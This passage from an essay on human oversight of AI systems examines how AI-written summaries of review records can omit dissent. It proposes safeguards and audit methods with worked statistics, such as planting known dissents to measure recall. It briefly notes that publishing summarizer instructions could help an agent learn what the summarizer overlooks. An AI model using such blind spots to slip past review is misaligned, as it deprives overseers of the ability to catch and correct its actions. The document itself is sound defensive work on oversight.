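The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors, apparently because they were no longer alone in disagreeing. Having the AI relay the juniors' own views backfired. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said, and the juniors watched their own arguments being ignored. Across the experiment, the groups followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time, so even the counterarguments, which juniors liked, did little for their influence.

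Only 12 juniors used each version, but the result is still a reason to attribute dissent to a person and link to their own words. Lee and colleagues also suggest asking every member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the group decides. Similarly, an overseer could have to explain in one sentence why a case can be closed despite a recorded objection.

No format helps if people are afraid to disagree. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence analysts are learning to stay silent, despite ICD 203, because of firings and revoked security clearances. The directive provides for an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints in confidence. An AI company could appoint someone similar, but that person would need protection too.

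### Names and corrections

The last line of the rewritten summary names the model, the version of its instructions and a responsible person. This makes it harder to blame "the review" for choices that somebody made. The line takes almost no effort to write. Publishing the full instructions could help an agent learn what the summarizer overlooks, but reviewers and auditors can see them without their being made public.

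The case for naming people rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. *ARISMA* asks scientists to record where AI entered their work, how they validated its output and which decisions people made. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight works only when an organization explicitly assigns it to trained people. They warn that giving someone responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. J. Ortiz should therefore be able to change the instructions and reopen a case, rather than only take the blame.

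Letting people correct a summary of their own words catches omissions that no one else would notice. Noveck, writing for Reboot Democracy, includes this chance to correct among the standards governments should meet when they use AI to summarize public comments. The best evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, where the minority gained influence over the group statement after members criticized the first version. Asylum seekers in Britain can't correct the Home Office's summaries because they can't see them.

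Having all ten log-file reviewers spend a minute checking the summary would take ten minutes of their time per case. Asking only the two dissenters would take two minutes and catch the most likely omissions. Corrections can also introduce bias. If the team that built the agent is allowed to comment, it will probably ask for milder wording, so the company should keep the first version and show who changed what.

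### Reviewers who read only the source

If all reviewers read the same summary, they all miss what it leaves out. Having some of them read only the source records fixes this. It also keeps a summary from shaping those reviewers' first impressions, as happened in the shopping experiment. Nobody appears to have tested this with people who oversee AI.

The company should choose these cases at random and include ones with reassuring summaries, which the random samples in Anthropic's computer-use monitoring leave out.

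This safeguard takes the most time, and the quicker ones add up too. In the earlier example of 200 transcripts a week, each transcript takes an hour to read and a short summary takes three minutes.

| Work each week | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading 200 short summaries | 10 |
| One more minute on each for counts, dissent and open questions | 3.3 |
| Opening one link per summary, at two minutes each | 6.7 |
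| Reading ten random transcripts in full | 10 |
| Total | 30 |

The safeguards triple the work from 10 hours to 30, which is still far less than the 200 hours needed to read everything. A team with only 10 hours could cover all 200 cases with short summaries, or about 67 with every safeguard. It would probably do best to read short summaries of routine cases and use every safeguard for those where a mistake would be serious. Something would then have to sort the cases, and the sorting would need checking too.

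### An audit with numbers

A company can't know which safeguards it needs until it has measured what its summarizer loses. The obvious way is to draw cases at random. For each one, a person reads the source record first, notes what an overseer would want to know and then looks for it in the summary. Suppose the person checks 300 cases and finds no omissions. If the true omission rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be

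> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent.

A sample of 300 records provides almost no evidence about whether a summarizer keeps rare warnings. If one record in 1,000 contains a critical warning, a sample of that size contains 0.3 warnings on average, and about three samples in four contain none. A summarizer that dropped every critical warning could easily pass. Collecting 60 real warnings this way would mean reading about 60,000 records.

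Planting dissents takes much less work. Staff add a known dissent to copies of 60 real records, such as a reviewer's comment that a deleted file contained evidence of a mistake. They run the copies through the whole pipeline and check which of these comments an overseer could still find at the end. If the overseer could find 54, dissent recall is 54/60 = 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 80 to 95 percent. Each check takes about a minute because the auditor knows what to look for.

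The interval accounts for chance but not for unrealistic test cases. If the planted comments are blunter than real ones, true recall will be lower than measured. It helps to plant obvious and faint dissents separately. Suppose the pipeline kept all 30 obvious ones and 24 of 30 faint ones. The total is still 54, but recall for the faint ones is 80 percent, with an interval of about 63 to 90 percent. The people who write the summarizer's instructions shouldn't see the planted cases, or they may tune the instructions to those cases alone.

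The audit should also include records on which everyone agreed, because a summarizer instructed to report dissent may invent some. If it reports no dissent in 60 such records, the rate of invented dissent is probably below 5 percent.

Even perfect recall wouldn't show that overseers make the same decisions as they would with the full record. To test that, the company assigns three reviewers of similar experience to each of 200 cases, randomly choosing two to read the source record and one to read the summary. Suppose the summary reader and the first record reader reach different verdicts in 30 cases, while the two record readers differ in 20. Because reviewers disagree even when they read the same record, the summaries account for perhaps ten extra disagreements.

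The direction of the changes may matter more than their number. If summaries merely added confusion, about half of the 30 changed verdicts would go from "investigate" to "close" and half the other way. A split as lopsided as 24 to 6 would happen by chance only about once in 700 tries. If 24 verdicts went from "investigate" to "close", the company would have good evidence that its summaries make reviewers more likely to close cases than the full records do.
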